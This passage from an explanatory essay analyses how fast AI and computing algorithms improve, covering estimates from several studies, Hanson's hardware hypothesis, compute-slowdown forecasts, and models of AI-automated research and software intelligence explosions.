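The finding of zero growth relative to dense Transformers holds only if the gain from mixture-of-experts designs does not change with compute. Gundlach and colleagues did not test this. They took a gain of at most twofold from earlier comparisons, most of which found about twofold or less, although one found threefold. Forethought argues that the gain grows with compute and cites two other studies, with estimates of 7-fold at 10²² operations and 20-fold at 10²⁰.

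The two estimates differ, but both papers found that the gain increases with scale. Part of the difference may come from what developers are assumed to hold fixed. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the number of experts, the separate parts among which the network chooses, stays the same. They acknowledge that researchers have since found better ways to increase that number as models grow, and that those methods may be scale-dependent. If so, the series in their example would show real growth against dense Transformers too, and an even larger share of total progress would depend on scale.

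Gains from better optimizers, the rules for adjusting a network's parameters, look closer to scale-invariant. In Gundlach and colleagues' ablation, AdamW needed 1.67 times less computation than simple gradient descent, and the two had similar scaling exponents. But the comparison depended on unusual settings for gradient descent, which performed very poorly with more than 128 examples per adjustment. With ordinary settings, AdamW's advantage would have looked much larger. Scaling studies of Muon, a newer optimizer, also report little change in the exponent. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge sees Muon's growing use and bolder changes in network design as signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more than they did from 2022 to 2024.

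Some later stages of training may work only at sufficient scale. Developers now improve models by rewarding them for correct answers to problems that a computer can check. A model that never solves any of these problems earns no reward and learns nothing. Forethought thinks it likely that the gains from this training grow with scale but finds no conclusive evidence, and no study has measured how the gain changes with compute.

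### How much comes from data?

Millidge mainly argues that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues cannot test this because they trained all their networks on the same collection of web text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han separated the effects of data and algorithms. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of recipe and text with up to 10¹⁹ operations and scored them on ten fairly easy question sets.

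Better data gave a 12-fold gain over the six years, and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The 2019 collection contained only web pages linked from Reddit posts with enough votes. By 2025, developers could use a crawl of the whole web and pick the pages most likely to improve a model with a trained classifier.

This result is compatible with a large gain from Transformers. Patel and Han's first recipe, GPT-2, was already a Transformer, so their comparison leaves out the move to Transformers, the largest change in Gundlach and colleagues' account. Patel and Han's 3.7-fold recipe gain is also in the same range as the small gains from newer Transformer components.

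Patel and Han found that data and recipes contributed mostly independently to the scores, but the gains in computation do not multiply. Separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to about 44-fold, while the joint gain they measured was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. As in the ablations, combining the separate improvements would exaggerate the total.

Scale could change the balance in either direction. Many innovations in network design keep very large training runs stable or make them fit in memory, which helps small models little. But careful data filtering may matter most for small models, which have little capacity to spare. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter. If so, filtering would resemble an algorithm with a small leading constant and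 a poor growth rate, which is useful only below the crossover size.

The choice of test also matters. Models trained on the Pile, a later collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than those trained on the 2019 collection of web pages. Patel and Han's questions are mostly in ordinary web English, so a test of programming or law might have reversed the result.

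### Estimates of the overall rate

The table gives the main estimates of how much less computation developers need each year to reach the same performance. The ranges are the authors' own and represent different kinds of uncertainty.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Public recipes and data, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) |
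| Gundlach and colleagues | Mostly network design, extrapolated to 2023 | about 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Published models, initial training only | 3 (1.5 to 64) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark scores, mostly initial training | 6 (2 to 50) |
| Epoch AI | All training, Anson Ho's personal estimate | 10 (2 to 50) |

The figure for Gundlach and colleagues is the annual rate implied by a 3,360-fold gain over 11 years. Cunningham and colleagues list somewhat higher figures for the same study, 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year for the largest models. Differences in scale therefore account for part of the disagreement.

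The estimates also cover different kinds of improvement. Ho and colleagues exclude improvements made after the initial training on text. Epoch AI includes them in its essay, citing an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought about a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. Epoch AI also warns that developers can train models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is for ordinary users.

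Some apparent gains come from computation that nobody counted. A developer can train a small model on the output of a large one and report only the small model's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied and took about 3% as much computation. A developer who already has the large model does save computation, but the result does not show that anyone could have reached the same quality from scratch with so little.

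The most extreme estimates of algorithmic progress come from small samples. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly, but by one estimate it used about a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolating from that pair would imply that training efficiency improves fivefold every month, or about 244 million-fold a year.

The highest rates are also hard to explain from the methods themselves. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, although both models are Transformers. Anson Ho thinks that better data and scale-dependent gains help explain the difference, but he is not convinced that they are enough together. A rate of several-fold a year is plausible for training as a whole, but the controlled experiments support a much slower rate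 for changes to network design at a fixed scale.

### Few innovations, found by experiment

The rare-breakthrough objection is right that a few innovations can produce most of a field's progress. If Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation is roughly correct, two changes produced most of the gain in network training over 11 years. When discoveries are that rare, the next one could easily take another decade.

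But both discoveries relied on experiments rather than a breakthrough in complexity theory. Vaswani and others introduced the Transformer in 2017 and supported it mainly with translation experiments, with no theorem about how its loss would fall with training computation. Hoffmann and others found their recipe by training many models of different sizes and measuring the results. Both took skill, but a company can hire more experimenters and buy more chips more easily than it can find another theorist able to make a breakthrough on the maximum flow problem.

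Large experiments may be the scarcer resource. Epoch AI's essay cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Researchers without access to large machines can propose innovations but cannot tell which ones will work at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues add that scale-dependent methods mostly benefit those who train the largest models.

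The recipe for dividing compute between model size and training data is a better example of the asymptotic-gains argument than the Transformer is. Correcting the 2020 recipe would have saved almost no compute in a run of 10¹⁹ operations, but at 10²³ it reduces the compute needed about 7-fold. Larger training runs made a new discovery more valuable, as the argument predicts. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grows with compute and is much bigger, but most of that growth came after developers had stopped using LSTMs. That growth explains why measured progress stayed fast, but it doesn't show that methods kept improving.

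Improvements in training data weaken the objection's other premise, that ordinary improvements run out and leave only rare ones. Filtering web pages takes effort and many trials, but no new theory. If the 12-fold gain from data also held for the largest models, adding it to Gundlach and colleagues' total would cut the share of the two scale-dependent changes from 88% to about two-thirds. This estimate is rough because the studies cover different years and use different tests. Gains from filtering are also limited, since most of Patel and Han's collections are selections from the same web crawl, and developers can filter a fixed stock of pages only so well.

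## What happens to algorithmic progress if compute stops growing

The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues say energy, chip supply and regulation could slow this growth, and they expect algorithmic progress to slow too if it does.

Asymptotic improvements would still speed up programs if problems stopped growing. In the earlier worked example, researchers reduce an exponent by 0.5 once every 20 years, which makes a program with a million items 41% faster each year on average. That rate holds as long as the discovery rate does, even if the problem size never changes. But growth in problem size can offset part of a decline in discoveries. Suppose the discovery rate halves over 20 years. The average improvement falls to 30% a year if problem sizes double every two years in the meantime, and to 19% if they stay at a million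 items.

Better algorithms can still let people solve larger problems on the same machine, but once an algorithm takes n steps for a problem of size n, larger problems require more steps.

If researchers need faster machines to find better algorithms, a halt in hardware progress would reduce the number of discoveries as well as their value.

### Hanson's test

In 2013 Hanson suggested on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that researchers might need faster machines to explore new ideas. This could be tested because serial hardware, which performs one step at a time, had recently begun to improve more slowly, while parallel hardware, which performs many steps at once, had not. If he was right, serial algorithms would improve more slowly and parallel algorithms would improve as fast as before. Algorithmic progress would then slow by a comparable amount once parallel hardware slowed too, because chips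 would need reversible computing (a way of saving energy by not erasing information).

Until the mid-2000s, engineers could make transistors smaller and run them faster without the chip using more power, a pattern called Dennard scaling. *The Bases of Association Rules of High Confidence* (2018) describes how, when this pattern broke down, makers of mainstream hardware turned to multiple cores instead of faster ones.

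Published algorithms did not follow this timing. By the count in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, improvements in exact serial algorithms peaked about 30 years before serial hardware slowed, and improvements in parallel algorithms peaked long before ordinary computers had several cores. Tontici (2024) found in *Progress in Parallel Algorithms* that parallel improvements led serial ones. This is the direction Hanson predicted, but the lead dates from the 1980s, about 20 years too early for the change in hardware to have caused it.

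A count of published improvements is a poor test of Hanson's idea, because theorists can prove how fast an algorithm is without running it. The count also leaves out known algorithms that become useful because of parallel hardware. Tontici's thesis examines the work of a parallel algorithm, which is its total number of steps, and its span, the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. Adding a million numbers takes about a million additions, but if processors add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, the longest chain is only 20 additions. A thousand processors can finish in about a thousand steps, compared with a million for one processor. An algorithm that shortens the span but adds work is useful only on a machine with enough processors, so it may go unused until such machines exist, just as an algorithm with a large leading constant may go unused until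 problems are large enough.

Timings of working software give mixed support for Hanson's explanation. Bixby's figures for one class of linear programs show great progress before 2004 and little afterward, which roughly matches the slowdown in serial hardware. But mixed integer programming software kept doubling in speed every year until at least 2007. Both developments came before Hanson wrote, so they can test how well his explanation fits the past but can't test his prediction.

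Language models are the most favorable case. A Transformer, unlike an LSTM, can process all the tokens of a training passage at once, which suits parallel chips. Developers switched to Transformers, and training efficiency rose quickly. However, the compute-equivalent gain counts operations rather than training time, so it doesn't show how much of the Transformer's success came from running in parallel.

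Hanson's prediction pairs each kind of algorithm with its own kind of hardware, and AI-found algorithms have made it harder to test. The 2026 reduction in the matrix multiplication exponent is an advance in serial algorithms, but it came from a model that needs parallel hardware. Parallel machines may therefore speed up the discovery of serial algorithms.

No published study appears to settle the question. A study would have to compare serial and parallel algorithms before and after the mid-2000s, controlling for the number of researchers and problems that already had optimal algorithms. Hanson's prediction about a slowdown in parallel hardware cannot be tested yet because the computing power used for AI is still growing quickly.

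### A model in which compute drives research

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) turned an idea like Hanson's into a forecast. They measure AI progress by a system's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do software tasks that the system can complete in 50% of attempts. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The computing power that companies use for research and training also grew exponentially over those years.

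The model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon depends on training compute C multiplied by an efficiency factor A, which rises as algorithms improve:

time horizon = F(A × C).

The second is the formula for algorithmic progress from the earlier comparison of the two arguments, with experimental compute E in place of research labor:

yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

As before, β sets how quickly progress gets harder, while λ sets how much additional experiments help. The growth rate of efficiency (A) is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β, where E is experimental compute, so it stays constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. If A grows more slowly than this, the ratio rises and progress speeds up, and if A grows faster, the ratio falls and progress slows. The growth rate of efficiency therefore settles at λ/β times that of experimental compute.

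Whitfill and colleagues assume that training compute and experimental compute grow together. The growth rate of the time horizon is then

γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute,

where γ is the percentage increase in time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. Since the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, γ must have been constant too. If it remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a doubling takes 14 months instead of seven.

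The estimate of γ is about 0.45, and the value of 0.95 for λ/β comes from separate work on OpenAI. With these values, ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long if algorithms stay the same. Ten times as much compute for both training and experiments eventually makes it 7.7 times as long, because the experiments also lead to better algorithms.

To check that γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family uses nearly the same methods at every size. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after an adjustment for how well each model's size matched its training data. They do not consider this decisive, because they tested only two families and the relationship still flattened somewhat for the largest models. A constant γ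 would also fit other theories of algorithmic progress.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI systems then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones have longer delays because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown. For a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability, the delay is two years if γ stays constant, but seven years if γ declines in line with the flattening in the data.

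METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the time horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, so the milestones will probably arrive earlier than forecast whether or not compute growth slows. The faster pace also casts doubt on the assumption that the time horizon grew at a constant rate.

### What the model implies for a complete halt

Whitfill and colleagues modeled a slowdown, but their second equation also implies that if experimental compute stopped growing altogether, algorithms would keep improving at a falling rate. If efficiency were tripling every year when compute stopped growing, and β were 1 (roughly consistent with λ/β = 0.95 if λ is also near 1), efficiency would rise 2.1-fold in the first year but only 10% in the tenth. After ten years it would be 12 times as high, compared with 59,000 times if it had kept tripling.

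In the model, compute affects algorithmic progress only because researchers use it for experiments. A is the same multiplier at every scale, so this slowdown does not depend on the value of asymptotic improvements. If many improvements are scale-dependent, a halt in compute growth would slow progress further, because new methods would bring smaller gains than they would have in larger training runs.

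The weakest part of the model is its assumption that experiments are the only input to research. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers as an input, using an estimate that labor accounts for about two-thirds of research input at OpenAI and compute for one-third. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The result changes little, even though labor has the larger weight, because OpenAI's compute has grown much faster than its staff, which has grown 1.6-fold a year.

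A complete halt in compute growth looks less severe when labor is included. If compute stayed constant and the staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, the same figures imply that efficiency would rise by about 35% a year indefinitely. That is far below the 3.5-fold yearly gain (95% range roughly 2 to 37) that Whitfill and colleagues estimate for recent years.

Some evidence also points against a close link between compute and algorithmic progress. MIT CSAIL reports that Ho and colleagues found that growth in compute sped up over the period they studied, but found no speedup or slowdown in algorithmic progress. If experiments were the main input to algorithmic progress, it should have accelerated too. This evidence is weak because their data cover the compute used to train published models, not the compute used for experiments, and their estimate of algorithmic progress is too uncertain to rule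 out a moderate acceleration.

### How fast did algorithms improve at a fixed scale?

Another way to forecast the effect of a halt in compute growth is to estimate how much past algorithmic progress would have happened without larger training runs. Forethought does this in its 2026 note, using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' study. With compute growing as it did, algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient from 2017 to 2025, doubling in efficiency about every 7 months. For training runs held at 10¹⁸ operations, they became 155 times more efficient, doubling about every 13 months.

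Even the slower rate depends on the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Forethought points out that this switch accounts for almost all of the 155-fold gain, so the doubling time would be far longer without it.

These figures are out of date, because Gundlach and colleagues have since halved their estimate of the total gain up to 2023. They now estimate a gain of about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ operations, compared with a 32-fold improvement in hardware over ten years of Moore's law. The two fixed-scale estimates are for training runs of different sizes, so the revision does not explain all of the drop from 155-fold to 20-fold. But both versions of the study support Forethought's main point, that progress at a fixed scale was much slower than usually estimated.

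The obvious forecast is that algorithmic progress would also be slow after compute stops growing. Forethought illustrates why this matters with a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10²⁴ operations. Its drafters assumed that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, after five years, a training run at the limit would be as effective as one 243 times larger today. If algorithmic efficiency instead doubled every 13 months, the factor would be about 25. At this slower rate, the limit would remain effective for longer than its drafters feared, and there would be less need to restrict research on algorithms.

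But the same evidence can support the opposite forecast. If improvements are scale-dependent, each increase in compute may make a new set of algorithms worth finding, and some sets may offer larger gains than others. Forethought imagines that compute stops growing after training runs reach 10³² operations. Researchers might then find many algorithms that offered no advantage at 10²⁷, and progress at that fixed scale could be faster than it ever was at smaller scales, so past rates would be a poor guide to it.

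Forethought does not choose between these forecasts. It argues by analogy that there are more algorithmic improvements to find at larger scales. The human brain is largely an enlarged primate brain, yet people can do many things that no other primate can, and there is probably more to gain from organizing 10,000 people well than from organizing ten. The case for slow progress is better supported because it rests on measurements, although these come from small networks.

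The timing of algorithmic progress may matter more than its average rate. When training runs grow fourfold a year, researchers have little time to explore methods for the largest ones. If compute stopped growing, they could spend several years catching up, and progress might stay fast at first. After that, there would be no larger runs to provide new methods to explore. Gundlach and colleagues add that some algorithms may perform worse than alternatives at small scale but better at large scale, and researchers limited to small runs would have no reason to pursue them.

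### Automated researchers

So far the only researchers have been people, whose numbers grow slowly. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what would happen if AI systems could do all AI research. Better software would let the same chips run more or better automated researchers, which would improve the software further. Progress could continue, or even accelerate, on a fixed amount of hardware.

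What happens to algorithmic progress if compute stops growing depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. In Eth and Davidson's simplified example, one automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. The table compares what happens if each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last with what happens if it takes one and a half times as many.

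| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed, harder case | Months | Papers needed, easier case | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the harder case, the difficulty grows faster than the number of researchers, so progress slows. In the easier case, the number of researchers grows faster, and each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into eight months, although real software would reach some physical limit first.

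Eth and Davidson use a parameter r for the returns to software research, defined as the number of times software doubles in efficiency or capability when the total research done so far doubles. Progress from automated research accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, though it can still be fast for a while. For example, if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year.

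### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in human research effort. Most of the estimates that Eth and Davidson collect come from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 |
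| Satisfiability solvers | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

For image recognition, Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field. That measure would be misleading if the average researcher became better or worse over time.

The figure for algorithms in general is the least reliable, and Eth and Davidson warn readers to treat it with particular caution. They divided Sherry and Thompson's median improvement of 28% a year by 7%, the approximate yearly growth in US programming jobs and computer science degrees. Few programmers or graduates look for new algorithms, and the 28% is an average over a history in which discoveries were most common in the 1970s.

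This estimate of r also applies only to problems with a billion items. For a million items, the median improvement is 15% a year, and the same method gives an r of about 2. For a thousand items, the improvement is 6% a year and r is about 0.9. The same research would therefore lead to acceleration for problems with a million items and a slowdown for problems with a thousand. An estimate of r from years when problems were growing may not apply once they stop growing.

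Eth and Davidson raise their estimates for language models because better training combines with gains from later stages, such as fine-tuning, and because new capabilities are worth more than efficiency alone. Their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. But this range comes from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year.

### Experiments need computation too

Adding researchers is of limited use if they have to wait for the same chips to test their ideas. To account for this, Eth and Davidson lower their range for r on fixed hardware to between 0.5 and 2, which leaves open whether progress would accelerate.

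Algorithmic progress might continue even if compute stops growing. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips could run more experiments. Automated researchers could catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear and analyze the results more thoroughly. They could work on methods that need little computation, such as better prompts. They could also learn about large models from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

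The last argument is weak for scale-dependent improvements. OpenAI predicted how a known method would perform at a larger scale, which is easier than predicting which of many new methods will overtake it at that scale. More efficient experiments don't fully solve this problem either. Suppose a method shows its advantage only in runs of 10²⁶ operations. Better software lets a company train a model as good as last year's with fewer operations, but it doesn't increase the number of operations the chips can perform, so the company can run no more experiments of that size than before.

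Training time is another obstacle, since the largest models take months to train. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. After a 30-fold gain, for example, developers could finish training in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an acceleration, not prevent it.

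Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the shortage of compute directly into their model. Research input is L^α × C^(1−α), where L is the work done by automated researchers and C is the compute available for experiments, which stays constant. L rises in proportion to the quality of the software. The returns to research are then

r = λ × α ÷ β,

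with λ and β playing the same roles as in Whitfill and colleagues' model. The factor α, which is less than 1, reduces the returns because only one of the two inputs is growing.

Davidson and Houlden use values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and conclude that progress would probably accelerate at first (about 60% likely). They also estimate that software progress would speed up about eightfold as soon as AI systems took over the research. Combining both effects, they estimate a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and a 20% chance that at least ten years would. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

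The figures that Whitfill and colleagues use are also reasonable, but they give the opposite answer in Davidson and Houlden's formula. With λ/β at 0.95 and labor's share α at 0.67, r is 0.64, so progress would slow down. Those figures come from one company, and Davidson and Houlden raise their own estimate to allow for automated researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous.

The formula may also overstate progress, because it treats extra labor as able to make up for missing compute without limit. If α is 0.67, a thousand times as much labor always produces about a hundred times as much research input, even with the same chips. That is plausible for work such as finding bugs or proving theorems. It is less plausible for comparing training methods if each comparison needs a minimum number of operations, because research would then stop speeding up once well-chosen experiments fully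 occupied the chips.

Fixed hardware would restrict some kinds of algorithmic research much more than others. OpenAI's model needed about three hours of computing for an average mathematical result, and proving a better growth rate for matrix multiplication doesn't require multiplying large matrices. No such proof exists for a new language model design, so its developers have to train the model to find out how well it works.
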